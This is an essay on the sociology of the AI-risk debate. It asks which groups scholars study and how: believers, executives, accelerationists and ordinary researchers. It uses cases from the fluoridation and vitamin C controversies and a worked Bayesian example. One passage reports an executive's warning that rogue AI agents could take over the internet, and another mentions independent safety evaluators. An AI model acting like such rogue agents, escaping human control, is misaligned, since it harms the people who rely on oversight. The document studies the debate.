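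- Own reasons is "yes" if the study sets out why its subjects are worried or unworried about advanced AI, in their own terms. It is "partly" if the authors mention those reasons briefly or mainly in order to classify or rebut them, and "no" if they leave them out or write about something else.

Struckman and Kupiec's study of the pause letter is fairly easy to code. Contact is "yes" because they spoke to 21 signatories. Own reasons is also "yes" because most of the paper consists of the signatories' reasons for signing and for worrying. The stance is sympathetic. They open with Allen Ginsberg's "Howl" and liken the AI race to the poem's monster Moloch, which they treat as a symbol of destructive social pressure. The group code is the least certain, since most of these signatories did not expect an apocalypse.

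Pérez-Urbina's study of AI executives has the opposite codes in almost every column. He used 14 published texts and had no contact with the people who wrote them. His stance is harder to code, because he tried to balance empathy with scrutiny and published his scoring rules to limit bias. It counts as critical because his stated premise is that the techno-supremacy doctrine ought to be challenged. The code for own reasons is "partly", because he records how executives answer worries about AI but his scoring doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

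| Study | Group studied | Method | Contact | Stance | Own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | AI safety community | Forums, forecasts, papers, prizes | Unclear | Critical | Partly |
| Thelot | Believers | Texts | No | Critical | Partly |
| Struckman and Kupiec | Pause letter signatories | Interviews, forms | Yes | Sympathetic | Yes |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | AI safety community | Interviews | Yes | Sympathetic | Yes |
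| Navaie | AI safety researchers | Coding of papers | No | Sympathetic | No |
| Gebru and Torres | Believers and optimists | Texts, history | No | Critical | Partly |
| Singler | Believers and transhumanists | Forum reading, one conference | Transhumanists only | Neutral | Partly |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Believers, accelerationists, present-harms critics | One text each | No | Critical | Partly |
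| Pérez-Urbina | AI executives and investors | 14 texts | No | Critical | Partly |
| Yeomans | Accelerationists | Andreessen's manifesto | No | Critical | Partly |
| Ranger and Ranger | Elon Musk | Public persona | No | Critical | No |
| Nachtwey and Seidl | Tech elite, Google employees | Speeches, magazines, interviews | Yes | Critical | No |
| Brockmann and colleagues | Tech elite | Tweets, websites, letters | One person | Critical | No |
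| O’Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | Questionnaire | Survey | Neutral | No |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | Questionnaire | Survey | Neutral | No |
| Bao and coauthors | AI scientists | Questionnaire | Survey | Neutral | No |
| Field | AI experts | Questionnaire, comments | Survey | Neutral | Partly |
| Gates | AI experts | Interviews | Yes | Neutral | Yes |
| Field, Douglas and Krueger | AI researchers | Interviews | Yes | Neutral | Yes |
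| Engdahl | Computer vision researchers | Fieldwork, interviews | Yes | Neutral | No |
| *Opening the Black Box of AI* | Software engineers | Interviews | Yes | Critical | No |
| Yampolskiy | Skeptics | Published objections | No | Critical | Partly |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | Skeptics | Published objections | No | Critical | Partly |

This sample is neither complete nor random. It leaves out journalism (such as Jasmine Sun's), Spencer Kaplan's unfinished fieldwork, authors' replies to one another, and several studies mentioned only in passing. It also leaves out some surveys, including a Pew Research Center survey that, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, questioned 1,013 AI experts.

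Some of the codes are debatable, and no second coder has checked them. In Navaie's scoring of alignment papers for good research practice, two coders agreed on 83% of 24 scores. Agreement on stance would probably be lower. The hardest case is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues. Navaie calls it an ethnography, but the material it draws on doesn't show whether the researchers met anyone. Its stance could pass for neutral, but it is coded as critical partly because other scholars read it that way. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites it, along with Gebru and Torres, as a criticism of the safety field for ideological uniformity and for excluding outsiders.

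### What to divide by

The table lists five studies of believers alone; five of executives, investors and accelerationists; eight of AI researchers and engineers; and two of skeptics. These totals cannot show whether scholars favor one side, because anyone who looks for studies of each group will find some of each. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret without knowing the size of each group.

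Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people with AI papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. If scholars had published ten studies of each group, there would be about 9 studies per 1,000 safety workers and 0.06 per 1,000 AI authors, a difference of about 150-fold in attention per head.

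The 1,100 figure is an estimate of staff at AI safety organizations, not a count of believers. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find the organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. Commenters objected that many people do safety research at organizations that don't use the AI safety label. One said that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The list also includes people who may not be believers, such as 50 at the European AI Office and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which is better known for criticizing the industry's present harms.

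Nor is 165,226 a count of skeptics. It includes safety researchers, scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study AI. Different choices give very different ratios:

| Believers | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 AI safety workers | 165,226 AI authors | 150 |
| 1,233 authors of two or more papers, all on safety | 165,226 AI authors | 134 |
| 9,634 authors of one or more papers, all on safety | 165,226 AI authors | 17 |
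| About 63,000 AI authors who see at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes | About 69,000 AI authors who see less than a 5% chance | 1.1 |

The second and third rows use Roytburg and Miller's counts of conference authors. The third is closer to a like-for-like comparison because the arXiv figure also includes people with only one paper. But a researcher can write about making AI systems robust without having an opinion on extinction.

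The last row applies two results from Grace and colleagues' survey, 38% and 42%, to all the arXiv authors. This estimate is very rough because the survey sampled a different population, but it changes the picture more than any other row. If it is even roughly right, the great majority of researchers who see a substantial risk work outside the AI safety field. Scholars who interview the safety community or read its forums are studying a small and unusual group of believers. They have paid little separate attention to the rest, who mostly appear as percentages in the same surveys as their unworried colleagues.

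Attention per head also matters less than it seems. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the population is 10,000 or 165,000. A group 150 times as large therefore doesn't need 150 times as many studies, although it may need more than the smaller group if its members differ widely in their work and circumstances.

Attention per person is a poor measure for executives, whose beliefs matter because of what they control. One study of the 19 executives and investors on Pérez-Urbina's list amounts to 58 times as much attention per person as one study of 1,100 safety workers, but that is no reason for scholars not to study the executives.

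Measuring attention per dollar makes large AI companies look neglected instead. Suppose the 1,100 safety workers cost $200,000 each per year, or $220 million in total, and a large AI company spends $22 billion. If there were one study of each, the safety field would receive 100 times as much attention per dollar as the company. Executives look neglected because so much depends on a few people whom scholars know mainly from their essays and speeches, and ordinary researchers because there are so many of them.

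Influence is harder to measure than money, and allocating scholarly attention by influence does not favor only one side. Navaie reports that Ahmed and colleagues mention the safety community's outsized influence on policy, which is a good reason to study that community more than its size would suggest. Scholars who want to understand who shapes AI should study both executives and safety advocates more intensively than they study the average author of a computer vision paper, though there is no agreed way to say how much more.

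### Counting the critics of industry

The case for a gap in volume is weakest if one counts all scholarly criticism of AI companies and technological promises. Pérez-Urbina's techno-supremacy doctrine combined ideas from an existing literature. Evgeny Morozov attacked "solutionism" in 2013, Kentaro Toyama the "cult of technology" in 2015, Meredith Broussard "techno-chauvinism" in 2018 and Ben Green "tech goggles" in 2019. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

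Other scholars write about hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) treats researchers and developers as largely responsible for AI hype, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) deals with promises about AGI. If such work counts as the study of optimists, they could easily be the most studied group in the dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 1,770 papers at the two largest AI ethics conferences between 2018 and July 2025. If 2% of those papers examined what AI companies claim or do, that would be about 35 papers, seven times the number of studies in the table that cover only believers.

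This argument shows that scholars haven't ignored the industry, but not that they have studied why optimists are optimistic. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* defines hype as claims about AI that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. A critic can show that a claim is hype in this sense without finding out whether or why the person who made it believed it. A company can also exaggerate what its products do without taking a position on catastrophe, and an executive who exaggerates AI's power may make it sound more dangerous.

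Some of the literature on hype covers more than optimists. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, cites the pause letter and a 2011 LessWrong interview about AI risk with Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. Counting every such work as a study of optimists would misclassify some of them. If criticism of companies' claims counts as the study of optimists, then criticism of extinction arguments must count as the study of believers. Nobody has counted both by the same rule. The industry probably attracts more critical writing, since it is much larger and affects many more people.

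The evidence does not support the claim that scholars have published more about believers than about everyone else. On a broad count, they have probably published more about everyone else. Counting only studies of why people are worried or unworried about advanced AI, there are too few about any group to rank them.

### How closely, and in what tone

There is better evidence for a gap in how closely researchers study people, but the gap is not between believers and skeptics in general. Researchers have interviewed more ordinary AI experts than believers about AI risk. The studies of experts by Gates and by Field, Douglas and Krueger covered about 125 people, while the table's two interview studies of worried people covered 38 in total. Some of the experts were also worried.

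Engdahl observed ordinary researchers more closely, watching computer vision scientists build models, construct the datasets used to test them and adapt other people's models to new purposes. The scientists could not fully explain how their models worked, but made sense of them together by sharing interpretations and practical tricks. Engdahl wanted to know how the work gets done, not whether it is cause for alarm. The 27 studies that Brown and colleagues found do not focus on that question either, because they deal with AI's impacts in general.

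Scholars have had the least direct contact with executives and accelerationists. Of the five studies of these groups in the table, only Nachtwey and Seidl's involved more than one interview, and that study was not about catastrophe. No study in the table both draws on direct contact with executives or e/acc supporters and explains why they are unworried about advanced AI. One good interview study would change this, and one may exist outside the table.

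Stance also differs between the groups, but not in a way that supports the complaint that scholars are uniquely hard on believers. All five studies of executives, investors and accelerationists are critical, compared with two of the five studies of believers alone. The other three studies of believers are sympathetic, but they come from people who share the subjects' concerns: a safety research organization, a proponent of better safety research and two students worried about their field. Without those three, the studies of believers are all critical too, but only two remain, and recoding Ahmed and colleagues' study as neutral would leave Thelot's as the only critical one. The table is therefore weak evidence of how outsiders in general treat believers.

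The clearest contrast is that scholars more often criticize people they study for their opinions or power than people they study for their jobs. Of the 15 studies of believers, optimists, accelerationists, tech elites or skeptics, 11 are critical. Only one of the eight studies of AI researchers and engineers is critical: *Opening the Black Box of AI*, which connects engineers' outlook with capitalism and imperialism. Researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk mostly benefit from this difference, because they usually appear as respondents in surveys of their profession. But when Yampolskiy singled them out for their skepticism, he treated them roughly as Gebru and Torres treated believers.

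The difference in tone remains even when researchers use the same method for everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the same questions to analyze three manifestos, including what future each describes and how much control it leaves to people. They criticize all three for making AI's course seem predetermined, but they describe MIRI's warning as "fueling profound and extreme fears" and the future imagined by DAIR, Gebru's institute, as "restorative and reparative".

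## Why one side gets studied more

Scholars may have studied believers, industry optimists and unconcerned researchers so differently because some people are easier to study than others. The best evidence on this comes from three scientific disputes unrelated to AI.

### Who cooperates with a neutral researcher

In *Captives of Controversy*, Scott and two colleagues describe their separate studies of ongoing disputes. All three meant to treat both sides alike but got far more help from one side than from the other.

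Pam Scott studied the Australian Animal Health Laboratory, which the government approved in 1974 to diagnose exotic livestock diseases. In 1981 farmers learned that CSIRO, the national research organization in charge of the laboratory, had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus. An outbreak would have closed Australia's export market for meat and livestock and ruined many farmers. The laboratory's supporters called the farmers irrational, and opponents accused CSIRO of empire-building.

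Scott had no stake in the outcome and knew almost nothing about the subject when she began. CSIRO let her see its files on condition that she clear anything she wrote with its executives. It then constantly challenged her conclusions. One supporter of the laboratory compared her work to "dung beetles digging in the droppings of time". The laboratory's opponents asked for copies of her papers, passed them around and invited her to speak to farmers' groups.

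When Brian Martin studied the fluoridation of drinking water, he wrote to 51 people in 11 countries and got 36 replies. Supporters and opponents replied at similar rates, but some opponents sent him many articles and names of people to contact, and no supporter did. He then interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents in Australia, most of whom were forthright and helpful.

After the supporters learned more about Martin's work, one of them, a professor, demanded to see anything that mentioned him before anyone else did. Another professor who was a supporter asked to approve any article that quoted him. When Martin sent a draft to all 17 interviewees, five of the six opponents commented on it, but the only supporters who replied were those two professors. One wanted nothing to do with the article, and the other asked to be left off the list of interviewees. For a later book, all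 three opponents Martin approached commented, but only 4 of 12 supporters did.

Evelleen Richards had the most lopsided access to the two sides. She studied the claim by the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that very large doses of vitamin C could help control cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic had found no benefit. Pauling and Cameron gave her an office at the Linus Pauling Institute, where she spent several months reading their files with little supervision and free use of a photocopier. The editor of the medical journal that had published both trials said he was too busy for an interview. The director of the National Cancer Institute was also too busy, and sent a stand-in who spoke guardedly with her for an hour. The National Cancer Institute released only documents she could request specifically, and she knew about those from Pauling's files.

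Scott and colleagues conclude that an even-handed study of a live controversy is almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility. That side is also more likely to court the researcher, while the better credentialed side has something to lose and tends to be suspicious. As a precedent, they cite a 1979 study of the dispute over psychic phenomena by the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch. Although Collins and Pinch said they were neutral about whether such phenomena exist, parapsychologists commended the paper and critics of parapsychology accused them of selective reporting.

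The evidence comes from three colleagues' accounts of their own research, and their even-handedness may not fully explain the hostility they met. Martin came to the subject through a colleague who was a prominent critic of fluoridation. The professor who demanded to see his drafts had read a report of a talk in which Martin described the suppression of such critics. A supporter of fluoridation could reasonably have taken him for an opponent. Still, the pattern appeared in three unrelated disputes, including one in which the researcher had no prior connection with either side.

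### Collins's objection

In *Captives and Victims*, a reply published in 1991, Collins accepts almost all of this description. He agrees that people will think a neutral researcher is on the side of the underdog, but he doesn't think this makes trying to be neutral pointless. He treats neutrality as a rule about how to do research, separate from the research's effects. Some physicists gave up nuclear weapons research because they feared its consequences, but he says those consequences had not affected how they did their work. Similarly, he worries that charlatans may use his findings on parapsychology, but doesn't think this makes the findings biased.

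In *Who's a Captive?*, Martin, Richards and Scott (1991) argue that treating both sides of a controversy alike affects what a researcher can find out. Such a researcher gets documents and interviews more easily from opponents of orthodoxy than from its defenders, so a plan to interview both sides equally may fail. They add that a researcher who knows a method usually helps one side cannot choose it neutrally, and that funders and career prospects influence which methods researchers use.

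Collins is right that a study can be fair even if its effects are lopsided. But unequal access is a serious problem for his position, because a researcher can't apply the same method to both sides if one side won't talk. Even a researcher as neutral as Collins wants may produce a detailed account of one side and a thin account of the other.

*Captivity and Commitment* (Martin, 1998) explains that *Captives of Controversy* is about differences in scientific credibility, correcting scholars who took it to be about helping the weak against the strong. The side with less credibility may have more money and power. If dying smokers sued a tobacco company, for example, an even-handed study would probably help the company, which has less scientific credibility.

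Martin had seen something similar when he wrote about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would disastrously cool the climate. Opponents of the theory, including the US Department of Defense, had more political power but less scientific credibility. When he circulated drafts, a prominent critic of the theory welcomed his work, but more than one proponent was hostile. In that dispute, the people warning of a catastrophe stood to lose from even-handed study.

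### Which side is orthodox about AI

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment research and the community concerned with existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. But Saphra also said AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

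The heads of the leading AI companies have since moved further. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies need to pace AI development and warning that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay or its general direction within nine hours.

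None of them proposed to stop building. Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". Berkowitz also suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

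Concern about catastrophe now has powerful supporters, but this doesn't make it scientific orthodoxy. The 2023 and 2024 surveys found AI researchers divided, and executives' statements can't settle a scientific question. Neither side has had the kind of authority dentists had in the dispute over fluoride.

Which view is orthodox also depends on where a person works. A worried researcher has the most to gain from a fair hearing in a university department where colleagues consider anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion a crackpot, but an unworried engineer might have the most to gain in a company whose chief executive warns of disaster. Still, an executive's essay is a poor guide to what employees feel able to say. Jasmine Sun described the stigma of the word "doomer" only two months before Amodei's essay appeared.

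If the pattern in *Captives of Controversy* holds for AI, believers should become warier of researchers as they gain standing, and skeptics should become more welcoming. The record so far fits this only partly. When concern about AI risk was more marginal, Vael Gates still got around 100 AI experts to discuss it, including many who doubted the danger. These experts were much more accessible than the officials Richards tried to see, so refusal to talk can't be the main reason scholars have rarely studied unconcerned academics.

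### Public forums and company secrets

Limited access better explains why scholars know so little about people inside AI companies. Ahmed and colleagues could trace the AI safety community through largely public material. AI companies disclose much less, and interviewers who have approached their staff repeatedly report difficulty getting access.

- For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), researchers conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many others declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy.
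- *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) is based on only 12 interviews for similar reasons. Some of the 12 would not answer certain questions because of their agreements with their employers.
- *Going public* (2023), a study of how commercial AI labs involve the public, also had a small sample. Its researchers knew that interviews might bring up trade secrets or corporate misconduct, and promises of anonymity may not have reassured everyone.
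- The researchers behind *Power and Play* (2024) wanted to know how company teams discuss AI ethics. Many teams would not let them in, citing the sensitivity of their work.

These researchers wanted to ask about ethics, a subject on which companies like to look good. Questions about whether a company's product might kill everyone would probably get more refusals.

Secrecy also affects what outsiders can read. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, a scholar who judges a company's employees by its publications will overestimate how optimistic they are.

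In her 1972 essay *Up the Anthropologist*, Laura Nader, an anthropologist at Berkeley, urged colleagues who had long studied the poor and the colonized to "study up", meaning to study the people and institutions with power over others. She expected them to object that powerful people are busy and don't want to be studied. She answered that anthropologists have had trouble getting access everywhere, and that overcoming it is part of the job. She suggested that they combine interviews with documents where they could not live among their subjects. Scholars of AI executives have used documents but done few interviews.

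Nader's advice applies to both sides of the AI dispute. Ahmed studied the safety community partly because it had money and influence, so that work also counts as studying up. But the advice suggests that scholars interested in power should also study people who are harder to read about.

Secrecy can't explain the whole gap, because effective accelerationists post in public and scholars seem not to have interviewed them either. Believers are also not always open. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed told Hendrix that some of her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism.

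Some of the most powerful believers now run AI companies, so secrecy should shield them from researchers as much as it shields optimists. Studies based on forums would then cover a shrinking share of the believers who matter most. A recent change could make these companies easier to study. According to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Amodei's plan includes offices, badges and company laptops for them. The evaluators' job is to monitor safety practices, not to find out why engineers are calm or afraid, but a company that can host evaluators could presumably host an anthropologist too.

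### Visible communities and ordinary beliefs

Scholars can find AI safety researchers through their forums, organizations and conferences. In the discussion that Hendrix hosted, Ahmed recalled meeting them at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley and noticing that they were "a tightly clustered community". When Sam Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she wanted to see what the community would do with it and how its ideas were reaching the press and policymakers. This is one scholar's recollection, but it is direct evidence of why she chose to study believers. Nobody could have met unconcerned researchers as a community in the same way, because they don't hold events for people who aren't worried about AI.

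To measure how tightly safety researchers cluster, Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written conference papers together. They used keywords to label each author as safety, ethics or mixed, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a single field. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps from coauthor to coauthor, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

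The divide is real but less sharp than these figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize how few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure would be 86.4% with random labels, so it mostly reflects how a few prolific authors connect the whole network.

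Roytburg and Miller could find safety papers by searching for terms like "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem". No list of terms would find the papers of researchers who are unconcerned about catastrophe, because they write about computer vision or translation in the same words as their worried colleagues. Scholars can identify these researchers only by asking them, so they know them mostly through surveys.

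Visibility alone does not determine what scholars ask about a group. Researchers in AI ethics are also a recognizable community with its own conferences and job titles, and scholars have interviewed many of them, including for the studies that ran into non-disclosure agreements. The interviewers asked how these researchers did their work and what obstacles they faced, but not why they came to care about fairness, perhaps because that seemed to need no explanation.

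The sociologist Thies writes in *Nothing to See Here?* that sociologists usually study the supposedly extraordinary and seldom study what counts as normal. Thies realized this while studying the Berlin police, who kept referring to "normal" citizens and neighborhoods. An AI researcher who expects the technology to be useful and occasionally harmful counts as normal in this sense. Believers once looked much stranger to other academics, as Saphra's comparison of them to religious recruiters shows.

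A belief that is common in one group can seem strange to outsiders. Faith in technology is ordinary in Silicon Valley, but sociologists have studied it for decades because it seems odd to them. Concern about AI risk was likewise not rare among the AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey. Scholars may therefore have overlooked unconcerned researchers mainly because the scholars are also unconcerned.

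After the events of September 2026, scholarly attention is likely to shift toward skeptics, who will become more visible and seem stranger. As concern spreads through the industry, a smaller share of believers will belong to the community that scholars know how to find. Meanwhile, opponents of a slowdown have a reason to organize, and organizations with names and members are easy to study. If worry becomes the norm among AI engineers, those who aren't worried will start to seem strange, and sociologists may ask about their training, employers and friends.

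### Scholars with a stake, and those who pay and publish them

Some scholars have a personal reason to study believers. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common in AI ethics, that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts talent and money from people AI is already harming. Anyone who accepts this argument has a motive to find out where the fear of catastrophe comes from.

Several participants in the discussion with Hendrix seem to have had that motive. Ahmed advised policymakers not to give in to the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety and said that speculative risks take up time they could spend on problems with testable solutions. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society called the vision of the future that Émile Torres attributes to the TESCREAL movements so wrong that "it's not even worth saying it's wrong". Torres, who spent ten years in those movements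 and worked on AI safety while there, now focuses on ethics and social justice.

These scholars also criticize people who aren't believers. Jenna Burrell, also of Data & Society, said that people in technology use the word "optimism" to shut down conversation. This would explain why scholars have been so critical of both executives and believers but have left unconcerned academics alone, since a professor who quietly doubts the danger doesn't compete for public attention or run a company.

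But having a stake can't explain all the attention believers get, because some of it comes from people who share their fears, such as the safety organization that published *Big Picture AI Safety*. Both rivals and allies have studied believers to understand them, while unconcerned researchers have been studied mainly by believers like Roman Yampolskiy, who wanted to change their minds.

Editors have also influenced which studies exist. Burrell and Metcalf edited an issue of the journal First Monday on ideology and power in AI, which included Ahmed and colleagues' study of the safety community and Gebru and Torres's history of TESCREAL. Both are among the four critical studies of believers in the previous section's tally. Burrell told Hendrix that she had looked for work on power that was struggling to get published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. According to Metcalf,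 earlier reviewers elsewhere had complained that papers were too negative about the community or generalized too much about people.

Metcalf and Burrell see such complaints from reviewers as pressure from a field that dislikes criticism. They may be right, but reviewers should also object when a paper generalizes from a few famous people. Either way, these reviewers made critical studies harder to publish. One editorial project offset much of this difficulty for studies of believers, and a similar journal issue on accelerationists or unconcerned researchers could quickly change the balance of attention.

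Funding also favors the study of believers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same source. Most of this money doesn't pay for sociology, but a field with generous donors can afford to survey and interview its members. No comparable funder appears interested in studying why some scientists are unworried. AI companies could afford such research, but they would have little to gain from learning that their staff have bad reasons for being unworried.

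Scarce funding also encourages researchers to use cheap methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about the obstacles to research with human participants. The main ones were lack of time, funding and access to participants. The survey was about studies of how AI affects people, but a sociologist who wants to study AI engineers faces the same obstacles. Reading a public forum costs almost nothing compared with a year of fieldwork in San Francisco.

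If rivalry is a strong cause, the executives' change of position should increase critical attention to believers. A scholar who thought talk of extinction was a distraction in 2023 has more reason to investigate it when the heads of four leading AI companies endorse a slowdown. Attention should instead fall if scholars study believers largely because the belief seems strange, since concern looks less odd once so many prominent people share it. Studies published over the next few years could therefore help separate the two causes. Funding complicates the comparison, because if donors and governments spend more on AI safety, they will probably also pay for more sympathetic studies of the people who work on it. A count of new studies would have to record who funded each one and what its authors thought of the danger beforehand.

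## How unequal study can produce unequal explanations

Unequal attention can distort explanations even when every study is accurate. A researcher who studies a group closely learns who pays its members, who their friends are and how their careers depend on what they believe. People in an unstudied group also have employers, friends and careers, but no one has written about how these affect their beliefs. Readers may therefore conclude that the first group picked up its views from the people around it while the second followed the evidence, even though no one has checked whether the second group was influenced in the same way.

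Evelleen Richards saw this danger in her own research on vitamin C and cancer, as she explains in Scott and colleagues. She had seen far more of Linus Pauling and Ewan Cameron's files than of their opponents'. She feared that revealing the non-scientific influences on the two men would make them seem biased, and that readers might presume their opponents "freer of such contaminating influences".

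Richards gave this as a warning and doesn't report that any reader made the mistake. She does describe a reader who welcomed social explanation for only one side. Charles Moertel, an oncologist who had worked on the Mayo Clinic's first trial of vitamin C, read a paper in which she analyzed both the case for vitamin C and orthodox cancer research. He found considerable objectivity in the first part and called the second a diatribe. He also complained that she had quoted him out of context, so he may have had other reasons for his criticism.

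### Ten studies against one

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten social causes might influence what people think about AI risk, such as an employer's interests, a teacher's opinions or fear of ridicule. Six of them influence believers and skeptics equally, and the other four influence neither group. Each study has a 20% chance of detecting each real cause and never reports a false one. Scholars publish ten studies of believers and one of skeptics.

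A single study misses a given cause with probability 0.8. Ten independent studies all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so at least one detects it with probability of about 0.893. On average, the ten studies of believers will find 6 × 0.893, or about 5.4 causes, and the one study of skeptics 6 × 0.2, or 1.2. Believers will therefore appear to have about 4.5 times as many social influences, even though the two groups are identical.

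How much should a reader infer when a study doesn't mention a cause? A reader who knows that six of the ten causes are real, but not which six, starts by giving each a 60% chance. If a study then fails to report a particular cause, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence) gives

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 55%.

One silent study hardly changes the estimate, but ten change it a great deal:

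| Number of studies | Real causes found, on average | Chance that an unreported cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 43% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 14% |

Readers are misled if they count only the causes that researchers report. Including a share of the causes not found gives the same total for both groups. For skeptics, the 1.2 causes found plus 55% of the 8.8 not found is about 6. For believers, the 5.4 found plus 14% of the 4.6 not found is also about 6.

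The example assumes that the ten studies are independent. If they all draw on the same forums and famous writers, they may provide only as much evidence as three independent studies, and the apparent difference between the groups falls from a factor of 4.5 to about 2.4. The example also assumes that every study is equally likely to detect a cause. A questionnaire with only opinion questions cannot detect a teacher's influence, so its results leave the probability at 60%, however many people fill it in. The large surveys of AI researchers mostly collected opinions. Scholars can therefore survey a group many times and still learn little about the social causes of its beliefs.

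Hostile researchers could widen the gap. They may look harder for unflattering causes and may also report some that aren't real. Suppose each of the ten studies of believers has a 10% chance of reporting each of the four false causes. Together they would report about 2.6 false causes on average, bringing the total number of reported causes to 8.0, compared with 1.2 for skeptics. More studies of this kind would add to the expected number of false causes, because none of them corrects earlier errors.

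### The fluoridation literature

The closest real case is the one-sided research on water fluoridation. Martin (1989) found in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* that sociologists' explanations of the opposition mostly did not hold up.

An early study found that opponents of fluoridation were less likely to have finished high school. Later researchers found that both the most and the least educated people favored it, while those in between were more opposed. The most popular theory was alienation, the idea that people who felt powerless seized on fluoridation as a symbol of everything that others imposed on them. But Robert Crain and two colleagues, who gathered information on more than 700 cities, found that the most educated communities had the most trouble introducing it. The theory that voters were confused did better, because it explained why large majorities in favor often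 turned into majorities against during a referendum campaign, when voters heard experts disagree and chose what seemed the safe option. It did not explain how opponents kept campaigning in so many cities for so many years.

Martin found no studies of the social psychology of leading supporters of fluoridation, apart from some comments in a history of the subject. He had little trouble suggesting social causes for their support when he looked for them. In *Studying the Fluoride Controversy* (2025), he recalls asking why dentists would promote a measure that meant fewer cavities to fill. He concluded that they were sincere, but that fluoridation also raised their profession's prestige by associating it with science. They could have campaigned against sugar in children's food instead, but that would have meant fighting the food industry and not just groups of citizens.

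Martin also found that people on both sides held consistent sets of views. Supporters told him that fluoridation was beneficial, safe and ethical, and that governments should decide on it with expert advice. Opponents rejected all four claims. Nobody told him that it worked very well but was unethical. A researcher who interviewed only opponents might have taken this consistency as a sign of ideology.

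Martin's explanation of the supporters is plausible but largely untested. His 2025 essay also appeared in the collection *Fluoride Harm*, so he is not writing for a neutral audience. Still, he shows that earlier researchers' failure to discuss supporters was poor evidence that social causes had not influenced those supporters.

The assumption that supporters were right also affected how researchers measured ignorance. In 1977, Arcus-Ting, Tessler and Wright asked people who had signed a petition against fluoridation to agree or disagree with twelve statements. One statement was that the long-term effects of fluoride had not been thoroughly tested, and the researchers counted agreement as a wrong answer. Some signers favored fluoridation, and they scored better on all twelve statements than the signers who opposed it. The researchers concluded that opponents were misinformed. As Martin points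 out, reputable scientists disagreed with some of the "correct" answers, and the supporters may have scored better because the answers came from their own side.

Scientists are still investigating those long-term effects. In August 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency published its plan for assessing whether fluoride in drinking water harms children's brain development, but it has not yet reached a conclusion (EPA, 2026). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Fluoride the Only Chemical Trump’s EPA Will Strictly Regulate?*, a 2024 federal report linked high exposure to lower IQ scores. A review the same year found that fluoridated water may do less good now that fluoride toothpaste is common. None of this proves that the opponents of the 1950s were right, since harm at high doses doesn't imply harm at the doses used in fluoridation. But it is a reason not to call people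 ignorant for doubting that the testing was complete.

### Stance as a cause on its own

Martin blames the one-sided explanations on the researchers' conviction that fluoridation was correct, not on the attention gap. That conviction, he argues, led them both to study only the opponents and to look for something wrong with them. If he is right, more studies of supporters would not have helped much, because the same researchers would have said that supporters simply accepted the science.

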